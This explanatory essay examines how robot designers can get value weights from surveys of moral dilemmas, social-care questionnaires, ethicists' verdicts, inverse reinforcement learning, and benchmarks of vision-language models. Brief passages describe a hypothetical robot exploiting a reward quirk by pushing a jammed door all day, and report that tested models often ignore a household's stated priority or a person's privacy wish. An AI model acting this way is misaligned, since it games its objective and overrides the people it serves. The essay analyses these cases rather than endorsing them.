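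An engineer may reply that the robot only needs to act correctly. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Seth Lazar restates his own non-consequentialist theory in this way for a practical reason, so that he can apply decision theory to it when outcomes are uncertain. This is probably the best reason for a robot designer to do the same. But, as with the care robot's options, verdicts about outcomes that are certain give only a ranking. To set the distances between Ana's utilities, the designer needs to know whether she would take an action with a small chance of knocking the man off the bridge, and the designer can't learn that from her answers to the original cases.

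### Measuring the values first

The most promising reply to the charge of arbitrariness is to measure people's values separately, before looking at how they judge the dilemmas. Dale Cohen and his colleagues do this by asking people how much they personally value various people, animals and things, on a scale where a chimpanzee is worth 1,000. Someone who values a thief half as much as a chimpanzee answers 500 for the thief. Answers vary, so each item has a spread of values, and the spreads for two items may overlap. Other researchers infer the values from the judgements they want to explain. For example, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) fitted utilities to people's choices about which pedestrians a self-driving car should save.

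Cohen and Quinlan, in *Why moral judgments change across variations of trolley-like problems* (2025), used these values to predict what other people would do. In each dilemma, one person was about to die, and the participant could save them, but another person would die instead. The two people came from a list of 23 types, such as a thief, a nun, a judge and an astronaut. The program predicts the choice with a random walk. It repeatedly draws a value for each person from that person's spread of values and takes a step towards saving whoever has the higher one. The walk ends in a choice once it has gone far enough in one direction. The more the two spreads overlap, the longer the walk takes and the less consistently it ends in saving the more highly valued person.

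In a simplified version, the astronaut's number is higher than the thief's in 70 per cent of draws, and the program decides when one side is three draws ahead. It then saves the astronaut about 93 per cent of the time. If saving the astronaut requires acting, and a reluctance to act gives "do nothing" a head start of one draw, the figure falls to about 82 per cent. Reluctance matters most when the two people's values are close. If the values were equal, the same head start would reduce the chance of acting from 50 to 33 per cent.

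In Cohen and Quinlan's first experiment, 74 students chose to act 38 per cent of the time, although acting would have saved the more highly valued person in about half the dilemmas. A model that used the measured values but left out reluctance to act accounted for 52 per cent of the variation in choices and response times. Adding that reluctance, and some allowance for faster answers when participants had to do the killing themselves, raised the figure to 89 per cent. When the researchers fitted the model to part of the data and predicted the rest, the figure was 82 per cent. Wilson and Scheutz reported no test of this kind for their six scenarios.

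Cohen and Quinlan then tried to change how reluctant participants were to act. In their second experiment, the person in danger faced being tortured to death over several days, and participants acted 44 per cent of the time. In the third, participants could sometimes save the person in danger by giving the other person a humane lethal injection, and overall they acted 48 per cent of the time. Cohen and Quinlan had predicted both changes. They argue that people weigh how bad it would be to wrongly do nothing against how bad it would be to wrongly act, and that the footbridge case differs from the switch case because wrongly acting seems worse there.

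This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to six ratings, because the values came from different people doing a different task. But Cohen and Quinlan estimated the reluctance from the same choices they were trying to explain, and their account relies on reluctance to distinguish the footbridge from the switch. They did not test the footbridge case, and all their dilemmas set one life against one other. When participants had to kill the other person themselves instead of leaving it to someone else, the share who acted in the first experiment fell only from 39 to 36 per cent, and strangling made no significant difference. The gap between the switch and the footbridge is usually far larger.

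The estimate of reluctance can also account for much of the match. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations*, by Cohen, Quinlan and Liu (2023), used values from American students to predict the choices of students in Britain and China. The values alone accounted for at least 84 per cent of the variation in the British students' choices. For the Chinese students, they accounted for 32 per cent, and adding one number for reluctance raised this to 93 per cent. That is a large gain from one number, but the researchers needed the Chinese choices to estimate it, and without it the American values predicted those choices poorly.

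Cohen and Quinlan acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish a greater reluctance to act from a higher value placed on the person whom acting would kill. They favour reluctance because of evidence from other kinds of decision. The difference hardly matters for predicting choices, but a robot's designer would need to know which explanation is correct. If people give the man on the footbridge extra value, the robot should protect him from other dangers too, but if they are reluctant to act, it should only be less ready to push him.

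### Predicting a judgement and justifying it

Suppose a later version of the model predicted every judgement perfectly. A robot that acted on Cohen's values would then save the astronaut and let the thief die, because that is what people tend to do. In the model, saving the person with the lower value is an "error", which means only that the participant failed to choose what they were trying to choose. But if a programmer copied the model into a rescue robot, the robot would have a policy of saving the person with the higher value. Many people who would favour the astronaut in a questionnaire would be appalled if an ambulance service did so, since it is supposed to treat the thief's life as equally important.

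The method may also exclude some people who object to ranking lives. Cohen and Quinlan excluded participants who saved the more highly valued person no more often than chance would predict, assuming they weren't paying attention. Someone who refused on principle to kill anyone would do nothing every time. This would save the more highly valued person in about half the dilemmas, so the rule could exclude them too. It removed only 12 people across the three experiments, too few to change the main results much, though their answers may be the most interesting ones for a designer who wants to know what is right.

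Wilson and Scheutz's empathy factor raises a similar problem. Weighting people by kinship and group membership improves the model's fit. Most people would forgive a father for saving his own child, but a robot has no children. If it favoured its owner's relatives or compatriots in an emergency, it would show a bias that public services try hard to prevent. The designer would have to remove the weights that improved the fit, and could not tell from the data which ones to remove.

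What causes a judgement may still be relevant to whether it is right. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski describe Greene's argument that judgements against pushing are somewhat unreliable because they depend on personal force, the use of one's own muscles, which he considers morally irrelevant. If he is right about the psychology, that is a reason to re-examine those judgements. But a brain scan cannot show that personal force is morally irrelevant, because that is a moral claim. Someone who thinks it matters whether you lay hands on a person will reject it.

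Designers must also decide which human judgements a robot should match, since what people say they would do can differ from what they do. Quinlan and Cohen discuss an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues in which participants believed that five mice in a cage would receive a painful but harmless shock unless they pressed a button to send it to a single mouse in another cage. In the laboratory, 16 per cent let the five mice take the shock, while 34 per cent of people who read about the same situation on paper said they would. These figures don't show which group judged better.

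Predicting people's reactions is enough for some purposes. If Walter needs to predict whether Oscar will feel insulted when it picks up his orange balls, an accurate model of Oscar's reactions is sufficient, whether or not the reaction is reasonable. But a model of what most people would say can determine how much that reaction should count against the next team's lost time only if most people are right or if their agreement is itself a good reason to act.

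A modeller has to ask people specifically about robots. Wilson and Scheutz cite a 2015 study by Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, who found that people expect a robot more than a human to sacrifice one person for the good of many, and blame it more if it doesn't. Mikhail's participants were judging human beings, so a robot that matched their ratings perfectly could still be blamed for not pulling the lever when a person would be forgiven.

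## Obtaining the numbers from people

Judgements about trolley problems do little to help a designer decide how much an ordinary slight should count. Economists who study social care use a more direct method: they ask people to compare descriptions of daily life, some of which mention how it feels to receive help, and calculate weights from the answers. As in Cohen's work on moral dilemmas, they measure the values before anyone uses them to make a decision.

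### From a list of statements to a weight

In Britain, social care means long-term help with activities such as washing, dressing, eating meals and getting out of the house. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a questionnaire that scores how well people live with that help. It covers eight parts of life: personal cleanliness, a clean home, food and drink, safety, social contact, occupation, control over daily life, and dignity. *Quality of life in a broader perspective* points out that the last two go beyond the health and mobility that health questionnaires usually measure. *Outcomes of social care for adults* (Netten, Burge and colleagues, 2012) describes how ASCOT's weights were developed.

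ASCOT defines dignity as the psychological effect of care on someone's "personal sense of significance". This covers only the part of felt dignity that depends on how others help and treat the person. In test interviews, some people felt bad about themselves just because they needed help, however well their carers treated them. Netten and colleagues added a separate question about this feeling and did not count the answer in the score.

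Each part of life has four levels, from ideal to very poor. The main method for weighting them is best-worst scaling, in which a respondent reads a list with one statement about each part of life and picks the best and the worst. This table paraphrases one of the lists and adds the numbers the researchers later calculated.

| Statement | Coefficient | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| My home is as clean as I want | 5.06 | 0.863 |
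| I feel as safe as I want | 5.16 | 0.880 |
| My meals are sometimes late or inadequate | 1.72 | 0.294 |
| I don't feel at all clean | 1.14 | 0.195 |
| I have some control over my life, but too little | 3.17 | 0.541 |
| I have some social contact, but too little | 2.91 | 0.497 |
| My treatment sometimes undermines how I see myself | 1.73 | 0.295 |
| I do nothing that I value or enjoy | 1.00 | 0.170 |

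In the researchers' illustration, the respondent picks safety as the best. The interviewer removes that line and asks for the worst of the remaining seven, and the respondent picks "not feeling clean". The respondent then picks the next best and the next worst. Each person worked through eight lists and so made 32 choices.

A statistical model converts the choices into coefficients. In its simplest form, the chance that someone picks statement *i* as the best is

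P(*i* is best) = exp(vᵢ) / Σ exp(vⱼ)

where each v is a statement's coefficient and the sum covers every statement on the list. For the worst, the coefficients change sign. With the coefficients in the table, about 45 per cent of people would pick safety as the best and about 1 per cent would pick the dignity statement. With safety off the list, about 15 per cent would pick the dignity statement as the worst. A computer adjusts the coefficients until they make the observed choices as probable as possible. The researchers used choices from about 1,000 members of the public and corrected for a slight tendency to favour whatever came first on the list.

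The researchers divided every coefficient by 5.86 so that having no control over one's life scores 0 and having as much control as one wants scores 1. The dignity statement therefore has a weight of 1.73 / 5.86 = 0.295. Someone whose life matched the whole list would have a total of 3.735.

Another exercise, time trade-off, connects these totals to length of life. The respondent compares ten years in some imperfect state with a shorter life in which care meets all their needs. If six years of the better life seem as good as ten of the worse one, the imperfect state scores 6 / 10 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that a state is as bad as being dead, and a few states scored lower. Netten and colleagues averaged the answers of 117 people about 64 states and found that the averages lay close to a straight line:

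score = 0.203 × total − 0.466

The state in the table scores 0.29. Suppose the carers changed their manner so that their help no longer affected how the person felt about themselves. The dignity weight would rise by 0.342, from 0.295 to 0.637, and the score would rise by 0.203 × 0.342, or about 0.07. Over ten years, that increase is equivalent to about eight months of life with all needs met.

Kant thought dignity could not have a price of this kind, and some respondents also declined to set one. At least one person in the pilot refused to give up any time and always chose the full ten years. In the main study, the researchers kept such answers and gave every state a score of 1 for those respondents. That respects their choice, but a refusal to trade then enters the average as a judgement that humiliating care is no worse than ideal care.

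### What the care index can do for a robot

ASCOT assigns weights to particular levels instead of asking how important dignity is in general.

| Level | Effect of help on how the person sees themselves | Weight | Control over daily life | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Improves it | 0.847 | As much as they want | 1.000 |
| 2 | Does not affect it | 0.637 | Adequate | 0.919 |
| 3 | Sometimes undermines it | 0.295 | Some, but not enough | 0.541 |
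| 4 | Completely undermines it | 0.263 | None | 0 |

This avoids the problem of Walter's dignity score, whose meaning changed when a programmer stretched the scale. It also takes the choice of weights away from the designer. Two surveys of the public about a year apart gave very similar weights, and Netten and colleagues found no substantive difference between the preferences of the public and those of people who used care services.

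The researchers still had to choose the eight parts of life, word the levels and decide whose answers to exclude. In one round, they excluded 91 of the 458 service users and 22 of the 500 members of the public. They excluded service users mostly for struggling with the task. The analysis therefore left out a larger share of the people who know most about receiving care. Few people with cognitive impairments could take part.

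The researchers also assumed that the eight weights can be added together. In the table, care that sometimes undermines a person scores only 0.032 more than care that completely does so, while having one's home exactly as clean as one wants, instead of adequately clean, adds 0.083. A cleaning robot could therefore raise the total by making the home cleaner, even if it went from occasionally humiliating its owner to constantly doing so. People may have given the two lowest levels similar weights because they consider any undermining treatment unacceptable, in which case a robot should avoid both. A robot that maximised the total would have a strong reason to stop undermining someone altogether, since that would add at least 0.342, but little reason to do it less often if it could not stop completely.

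ASCOT has a different purpose, to compare care services and help officials spend money well. It scores a lasting condition of life, whereas a robot telling a patient to calm down is a single event. To use the index, the robot's designer would have to decide how many such remarks move a patient from level 2 to level 3. Under the formula, a day at level 3 instead of level 2 counts the same as losing about 100 minutes of life with all needs met. Those are minutes of life, so they can't be weighed against the minutes Walter saves on the football field.

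The weights also come from members of the British public, who were presumably imagining human carers. Shiroiwa, Moriyama and colleagues (2019) estimated weights for Japan in *Development of Japanese utility weights for the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit*. Oscar is at work and receives no care, so the dignity question does not apply to him. A designer could borrow the method and write new statements about working with a robot, but the choice of statements would then be the designer's.

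### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, ask experts for verdicts on particular cases and have a program work out the rule behind them. With the roboticist Vincent Berenz, they applied this to a robot that helps in elder care. According to Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, the robot has seven duties:

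- honour commitments
- stay ready for use
- minimise harm to the patient
- do the patient good
- avoid leaving the patient without interaction
- respect the patient's autonomy
- prevent the patient from staying immobile for too long

At each moment, the program scores every available action on each duty with an integer, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. The table shows the scores at one moment, apparently when a medicine reminder is due. It leaves out three duties on which every action scored 0.

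| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot reminds the patient. It chooses by comparing actions in pairs, using a principle that the program learned from ethicists' verdicts. Adding up the scores would not have singled out reminding, because charging, reminding and looking for a task all total −1.

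Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give an example in which a patient refuses medicine. Telling an overseer scores 1 for preventing harm and −1 for autonomy, and keeping quiet scores −1 and 1. The ethicist's verdict is that preventing harm matters more here, so the robot should tell the overseer. Subtracting the scores of the worse action from those of the better one gives (2, −2), and the program stores this difference as a case. From a set of such cases, it learned to prefer notifying if any of these conditions holds:

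- notifying is better by at least 1 on harm
- notifying is better by at least 3 on benefit
- notifying is worse by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on benefit and 1 on autonomy

The refusal meets the first condition, so the robot notifies. If the medicine would prevent no harm, and notifying is better by 2 on benefit but worse by 2 on autonomy, none of the conditions holds and the robot accepts the refusal. If notifying is instead better by 4 on benefit, the robot notifies. The principle contains thresholds but no weights, and once notifying prevents enough harm, the robot notifies however large the loss of autonomy.

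Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, use the example of a car that may take control from its driver to explain how the program learns. The program starts by treating all actions as equally good, then raises the thresholds until the rule gives no wrong verdicts. In one case, a driver swerves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist wants the car to leave the driver alone, which scores 2 higher on autonomy than taking over. In another, a driver weaves between lanes for no visible reason, and the car should take over. Here, taking over scores 2 higher on lane-keeping but 2 lower on autonomy than leaving the driver alone.

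Many rules fit both verdicts. Suppose that in a new case, taking control is ahead by only 1 on lane-keeping and behind by 2 on autonomy. The rule the program learned from the first two cases rates the options as equally good. A weighted sum that counts lane-keeping three times as much as autonomy also fits both cases, but it favours taking control. If lane-keeping counts only one and a half times as much, the sum still fits both cases but favours leaving the driver in control. More cases would eliminate some of these rules. Until then, the answer depends on the form of rule the programmers chose.

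If two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction. The ethicist must then correct a verdict, add a feature that distinguishes the cases, or score an existing feature on a finer scale. This is useful because it makes the ethicist's reasons explicit. But an ethicist who can always add a feature can make almost any set of verdicts consistent, much as a modeller can fit Ana's choices by describing each death as a different outcome.

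This method spares the designer from inventing weights, but someone still has to supply the integers and choose the cases. None of the seven duties covers rapport or a patient's sense of dignity, so an action that embarrasses a patient without overriding their wishes would lose no points for the embarrassment. The method also depends on ethicists agreeing. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), Anderson and colleagues argue that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. That may be true of many everyday tasks, but the five ethicists mentioned earlier disagreed most about the refusal of treatment.

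The Andersons answer that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. But when the decision is whether to call a nurse, a robot already in the room may have to call one in order to leave the decision to someone else.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

A designer might hope to get the numbers by watching considerate people at work, without using questionnaires or ethicists. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described this problem in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for the rewards that would explain good behaviour, rather than using given rewards to find good behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that Ng and Russell thought a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a list of what to do in every situation.

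Suppose a care worker always knocks and waits a minute before entering a resident's room. If each minute of waiting subtracts 1 point and knocking adds *d* points, any *d* above 1 explains the behaviour. So does a reward of zero for everything, because then no action is better than any other. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin. In this example alone, that would make *d* as large as the designer allows, though nothing in the worker's behaviour supports a value that high.

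It also isn't clear what the reward is for. The worker may care about the resident's privacy, fear complaints or follow a rule about knocking. Any of these motives would lead to the same behaviour until the worker meets a deaf resident. A robot rewarded for privacy would then look for another way to ask permission, whereas one rewarded for knocking would knock, wait a minute and walk in.

People's occasional lapses make the problem somewhat easier. Researchers often assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always, and model the probabilities with the same kind of formula as in best-worst scaling. If the worker knocks on 88 per cent of visits, the total value of knocking exceeds that of walking in by ln(0.88 / 0.12), or about 2. Pairwise choices work the same way. If 73 per cent of workers who watch two videos prefer the Walter who asks to the Walter who helps unasked,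 the utility of asking is about 1 higher.

Even so, behaviour does not determine the reward completely. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour alone leaves any reward *r* indistinguishable from

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where *s* is the present state, *s*′ the next one and Φ any number attached to each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in its setting, two rewards produce the same behaviour only if they differ in this way or in situations that never arise.

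Suppose Φ is 5 in a resident's room and 0 in the corridor, and there is no discounting. The altered reward gives the worker an extra 5 points for opening the door and going in, and takes away 5 for leaving. These cancel out over a complete visit, so both rewards explain the worker's behaviour equally well. But if a designer gives a robot the altered reward in a building where one door has jammed, the robot can earn 5 points each time it pushes that door, so it might push all day without visiting anyone.

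Several recent papers try to narrow the possibilities. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) picks one reward by convention, which allows precise estimates but does not show that the person has that reward. A formula in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) implies that the logarithm of how often the person takes each action is always one reward that fits. For the care worker, that is −0.13 for knocking and −2.12 for walking in. A robot with this reward would copy the worker's habits perfectly, but the numbers only record those habits.

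The same paper narrows the choice by assuming that the reward is simple, for instance zero almost everywhere. This assumption suits a robot whose only aim is to reach a particular place, but it seems a poor one for considerate treatment, since a robot can offend someone at almost any moment.

Watching people in varied surroundings is more promising. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2022 proof that a learned reward will carry over to new environments, even if it is not fully identified, when the observed environments differ enough in what each action leads to. A designer could therefore observe care workers in buildings where some doors jam, some residents are deaf and some rooms have no door. The designer would then rely on more evidence instead of an arbitrary convention, which is an improvement if the designer has correctly modelled how the workers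 make mistakes.

### When the person makes mistakes

The care worker's 88 per cent gave a gap of 2 only because the designer assumed a particular level of consistency. The percentage determines only the gap multiplied by how consistently the worker acts on it. If the worker is half as consistent as the designer assumed, the true gap is 4. This does no harm if the worker is equally careless about everything, because doubling every utility changes no decision. But hurried staff may forget to knock more often than they forget the time, and a robot that learned from them would then give privacy too little weight.

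Netten and colleagues faced a mild version of this problem. People who found the questions difficult gave more erratic answers, which would have made their preferences look weaker. The researchers estimated how erratic different groups' answers were and corrected for it. They could do so because everyone had answered the same kind of question under fairly similar conditions. By contrast, nobody gives a care worker the same choice with and without time pressure while keeping everything else equal.

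Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They treat what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions as separate unknowns. A nurse who regularly talks over a patient may care more about speed than courtesy and choose accordingly. The nurse may instead want the exact opposite and always choose the worst way to get it, or want nothing and act purely from habit. Each explanation fits everything the nurse does, so further observation cannot show which is correct.

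Armstrong and Mindermann show that one can't reject the odd explanations on the usual ground that they are needlessly complicated. Once the behaviour has been described, all three explanations are about equally simple. The likely truth, that the nurse values the patient's dignity but gets tired and distracted, is more complicated than any of them, because it has to include a detailed account of human weakness. A program that looked for the simplest explanation would therefore tend to miss it.

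The designer needs an assumption about which actions are mistakes. A nurse who later regrets the interruption provides some evidence, but only if the designer trusts the regret more than the behaviour. That is usually reasonable, but it is a judgement about which of the nurse's reactions reflect the nurse's values, and the designer cannot learn it from the behaviour alone. A designer who uses learning from behaviour therefore does not have to write down a weight for dignity, but still has to decide whom to observe and which of their actions to treat as mistakes.

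### When worker, patient and bystander differ

People also disagree, and most of these methods merge their answers into one set of numbers. ASCOT's published weights are averages that do not distinguish between groups. When Netten and colleagues allowed for group differences, members of the public in London boroughs considered completely undermining treatment somewhat less bad than people elsewhere did. In robotics, *Evaluating Older Adults’ Interaction with a Mobile Assistive Robot* (2017) also averaged how clinicians, caregivers and older adults ranked possible tasks for a robot.

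Average weights depend on how many people of each kind take part. Suppose Oscar gives efficiency, his own dignity and prosocial concern weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and a player on the next team gives them 0.3, 0 and 0.7. The averages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. With the scores from the earlier table, asking Oscar first gets 0.84 and helping unasked gets 0.68. If the survey includes four such players, the averages become 0.26, 0.16 and 0.58, and helping unasked gets the higher score, 0.872 to 0.816. The weight on Oscar's dignity falls from 0.4 to 0.16 because more people with no stake in it have answered, even though nobody has changed their mind.

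The designer could average within each group first, so that the workers together count as much as the players. That prevents the larger group from deciding the result just because it has more people, but someone has to decide what the groups are and why they deserve equal influence. Making each person's weights add up to 1 also assumes that the outcome matters equally to everyone. It may matter much more to Oscar, who will be back tomorrow, than to a player who loses five minutes of a match.

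Individual weights avoid some of this. If one resident wants a robot to wait outside the door and a neighbour wants it to come straight in, individual weights can suit both, while an average would suit neither. But individual weights need a lot of data. ASCOT has 32 levels, and the researchers fixed one at zero, leaving 31 numbers to estimate. Each respondent made 32 choices, about one per number, which is far too few for a reliable estimate from one person. A robot could start from the population's weights and adjust them as it learned about its user, but the starting weights would matter most for new users, including everyone the robot meets only once.

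For people who cannot state their preferences, *Feasibility, validity and reliability of the ASCOT-Proxy and ASCOT-Carer among unpaid carers* describes a version of the questionnaire that someone who knows them well completes. Other people can answer but have got used to poor treatment. Netten and colleagues doubt that there is a neutral way to handle this adaptation. Taking their answers at face value gives a lower priority to people who have learned to put up with a lot, and correcting the answers means overruling what they say about their own lives.

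Giving each person their own weights doesn't help when one action affects several people. A robot might help a nurse wash a patient in half the time, which reduces the strain on the nurse's back but leaves the patient feeling treated like an object. ASCOT has a separate index for unpaid carers, but their scores can't be added directly to those of the people they look after. *Japanese preference weights of the Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit for Carers* reports that the British carers' index set the worst state at zero by assumption, whereas zero on the original index means a state as bad as being dead. Netten and colleagues list the trade-off between carers and the people they care for among the unsolved problems.

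The company that makes the robot often decides. Berlinger et al. (2026) examine ethical guidance that a team at Intuition Robotics wrote for the company's own products for older people living alone. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues give a robot cases from several moral theories because there is no agreed one. That spreads the influence more widely, but the designers still choose which theories to include.

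A better approach is to ask what gives each person a claim to decide. Netten and colleagues mention that the public pays for care through taxes, which is a good reason to use the public's preferences when dividing a care budget, but a poor one for letting the public decide how a robot should speak to a particular patient. The patient has the strongest claim to decide that, and the nurse has the strongest claim to decide how much strain their own back should take. Where the two conflict, neither should decide the trade-off alone, and the hospital could have them agree on a routine before the robot arrives. On the football field, the booking entitles the next team to a clear pitch at the agreed time. Until that is at risk, Oscar should decide whether he wants help with the orange balls.

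## Leaving the weighing to learned models

Agreeing on a routine in advance works only for situations that people can foresee. A robot in someone's home will meet many others, and engineers increasingly leave those decisions to a vision-language model, a program trained on large numbers of images and texts that takes in both and produces text. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a Google DeepMind system that uses such a model as the robot's "high-level brain". It observes the room, works out the steps of a task, hands the actions to a second model that controls the motors, and tracks progress until the task is done. The model's choices can favour some values over others even though nobody writes down a weight for privacy or dignity.

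### How the model picks an action

*Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tests how vision-language models choose when values conflict. It introduces the test with the example of a household robot that finds water on the hallway floor and a woman crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor before somebody slips, or ask the woman whether she would like it to sit with her.

The researchers give the model an image from the robot's viewpoint, a list of possible actions, and a short text describing the robot's task and any background the image cannot show. The model converts these inputs into numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation, using parameters learned in training. It then assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If the label for mopping has the highest probability, the model will usually output it, and a robot using the model would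 mop the floor.

A probability of 0.7 for mopping measures how likely that answer is to follow the prompt, not the utility of mopping. The calculation also has no term that a designer included for the woman's feelings, as the earlier sum had for Oscar's. But if a model picks the safer action over the kinder one in thousands of scenes, it ranks safety above kindness in practice.

### Thousands of imaginary homes

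Han and colleagues' test, RobotValues, contains 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 candidate actions, about seven per scene. Collecting real conflicts from people's homes would have raised privacy problems, so AI models generated the scenes in five steps:

1. A language model received the age, country, health, job and household of a real survey respondent, along with a room and a time of day. It wrote a situation in which reasonable people could disagree about what the robot should do.
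2. A model proposed 17 actions for the situation, each meant to favour a different value.
3. A model wrote how each person affected might react to each action. From these reactions, it inferred the value that the action mainly served, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence".
4. A model sorted these labels into ten norms for household robots: safety, consideration, privacy, security of sensitive information, efficiency, compliance with social rules, obedience to the owner's commands, accommodation of people's behaviour, honesty and loyalty to the owner.
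5. An image generator drew the scene as the robot would see it.

Another model filtered out poor material, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images. Of the 16,000 planned scenes, 54 per cent were kept.

Eight of the 17 values came from Abbo and colleagues' list, which includes dignity, but dignity is not one of the ten norms used for scoring. Sparing someone humiliation probably counts as consideration, and not deceiving them probably counts as honesty. So the published scores cannot show where a model ranks dignity.

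### Turning choices into a ranking

Han and colleagues tested ten openly available models used in robotics, most of them small by current standards, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters. They showed each model every scene five times, with the actions in a different order each time, and the model chose the action it rated most appropriate. Each choice counted as a win for the norm behind the chosen action over the norm behind each action passed over, unless the two norms were the same. For example, if a model chose mopping the floor, safety scored a win over the norm behind every other action except other safety actions.

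To turn these results into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each norm a positive number *w*, its worth:

P(*i* beats *j*) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

This is the formula from best-worst scaling applied to a list of two items, with w = exp(v). A computer searches for the worths that best explain the results.

Suppose safety beats privacy in 80 contests out of 100, and privacy beats efficiency in 60 out of 100. Worths of 6 for safety, 1.5 for privacy and 1 for efficiency fit both results. They also imply that safety should beat efficiency in 6 out of 7 contests, or about 86 per cent. If safety won only half of those contests, no three worths could fit all the results exactly, and the computer could only fit them approximately. Han and colleagues report the logarithms of the worths, shifted so that they average zero. Here, those scores would be 1.06, −0.33 and −0.73.

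Safety and accommodation consistently scored high, while privacy and security of information scored low for several models. Safety is the most common label, at 27 per cent of actions compared with 8 per cent for privacy. That alone does not explain the difference in scores, because a model that chose at random between each pair of actions would give all the norms about the same score.

It is harder to tell whether the models undervalue privacy. A single score averages over all the scenes, so a model that protected privacy at the bathroom door but ignored it over a shopping list would get a middling score. Little privacy may also have been at stake in these scenes. Han and colleagues did not ask people to choose among the same actions, so there is no human ranking to compare with the models' choices. Like rewards inferred from behaviour, the scores describe the choices but don't show what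 produced them.

Small differences between scores may also be unreliable. Researchers use the same method to rank chatbots from users' votes, and *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change which chatbots rank highest.

### Telling a model what to put first

If a household gives privacy more weight than the model does, the obvious solution is to tell the model so. Han and colleagues tested this by naming a norm in the prompt and checking whether the model chose an action that served it. They separated cases where the model's usual choice already served the norm from cases where it did not.

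| | Request matches usual choice | Request conflicts with usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| The ten models | 65.3–79.7% correct | 13.4–24.6% correct |
| Choosing at random | 34.6–35.7% | 20.1–20.4% |
| Always repeating the usual choice | 100% | 0% |

The last row follows from how the researchers defined the two groups. Six of the ten models did worse than chance when the request conflicted with their usual choice. They did sometimes switch, since a model that always repeated its usual choice would have scored zero, but some of the switching may be ordinary variation between answers. If a household asked a robot running one of these six models to put privacy first, and that went against the model's usual choice, the household would usually not get what it asked for.

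One possible explanation is that the models could not tell which action served which norm. To test this, the researchers showed them single actions and asked which norm each one served. Models followed requests more often when they had identified the norm correctly, but still in only 15.9 to 29.3 per cent of the conflicting cases. Using the original detailed labels in the requests, instead of the ten norms, also helped a little, with scores between 15.9 and 31.2 per cent.

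Further training helped much more. Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models, Qwen3-VL-2B, on 70 per cent of the scenes to choose the action that served a named norm. On scenes not used in training, its accuracy in conflicting cases rose from 18.0 to 77.8 per cent. So even a small model can learn to put first whichever value someone names, but it would presumably also put efficiency ahead of a crying woman's feelings if asked.

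The new scenes came from the same generators as the training scenes, and the same kinds of model labelled them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how those models use words such as "accommodation". On a separate test about answers to ordinary written questions, accuracy rose only from 48.0 to 53.5 per cent, though that test also used a different list of values.

The labels are open to doubt. Each action gets only one value, but mopping the hallway protects the woman from slipping, so it is considerate as well as safe. If the label is "safety", a model that has to be considerate gets no credit for choosing to mop. The labels are also based on a language model's guesses about how imaginary people would react.

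Two of the researchers checked about 100 items from each main stage of filtering. The filters averaged between 0.88 and 0.98 on individual criteria, where 1 means perfect agreement with the researchers' judgement, but the overall decision on whether to keep a scenario scored only 0.68. The checks covered the detailed value labels but not how these were sorted into the ten norms that the main results depend on.

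### Do stronger models do better?

Han and colleagues left out closed general-purpose models and found Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a planner designed for robots, too expensive and slow to test on all the scenes. Other researchers have tested stronger models on privacy, though with different tasks.

*Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) tested 16 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on structured text descriptions of rooms, people and sounds. When a task came with a privacy request, models put the task first in up to 86 per cent of cases.

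In *How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the descriptions with simulated images, video and sound. In one type of scene, the model is shown someone hiding an object and explaining aloud that they want to keep it private. Someone who doesn't know this then asks the robot to move everything on the desk. The model has to select every appropriate action from a list of three, one of which would disturb the hidden object. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected exactly the right two in 51 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random choice. No other model tested on these scenes exceeded 30 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash chose all three actions more than half the time, although it had identified sensitive objects well in an earlier test.

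The strongest model did much better than chance, but it still often followed the spoken command over a wish it had to infer. Writing out their reasoning first made two of the models more likely to obey the command.

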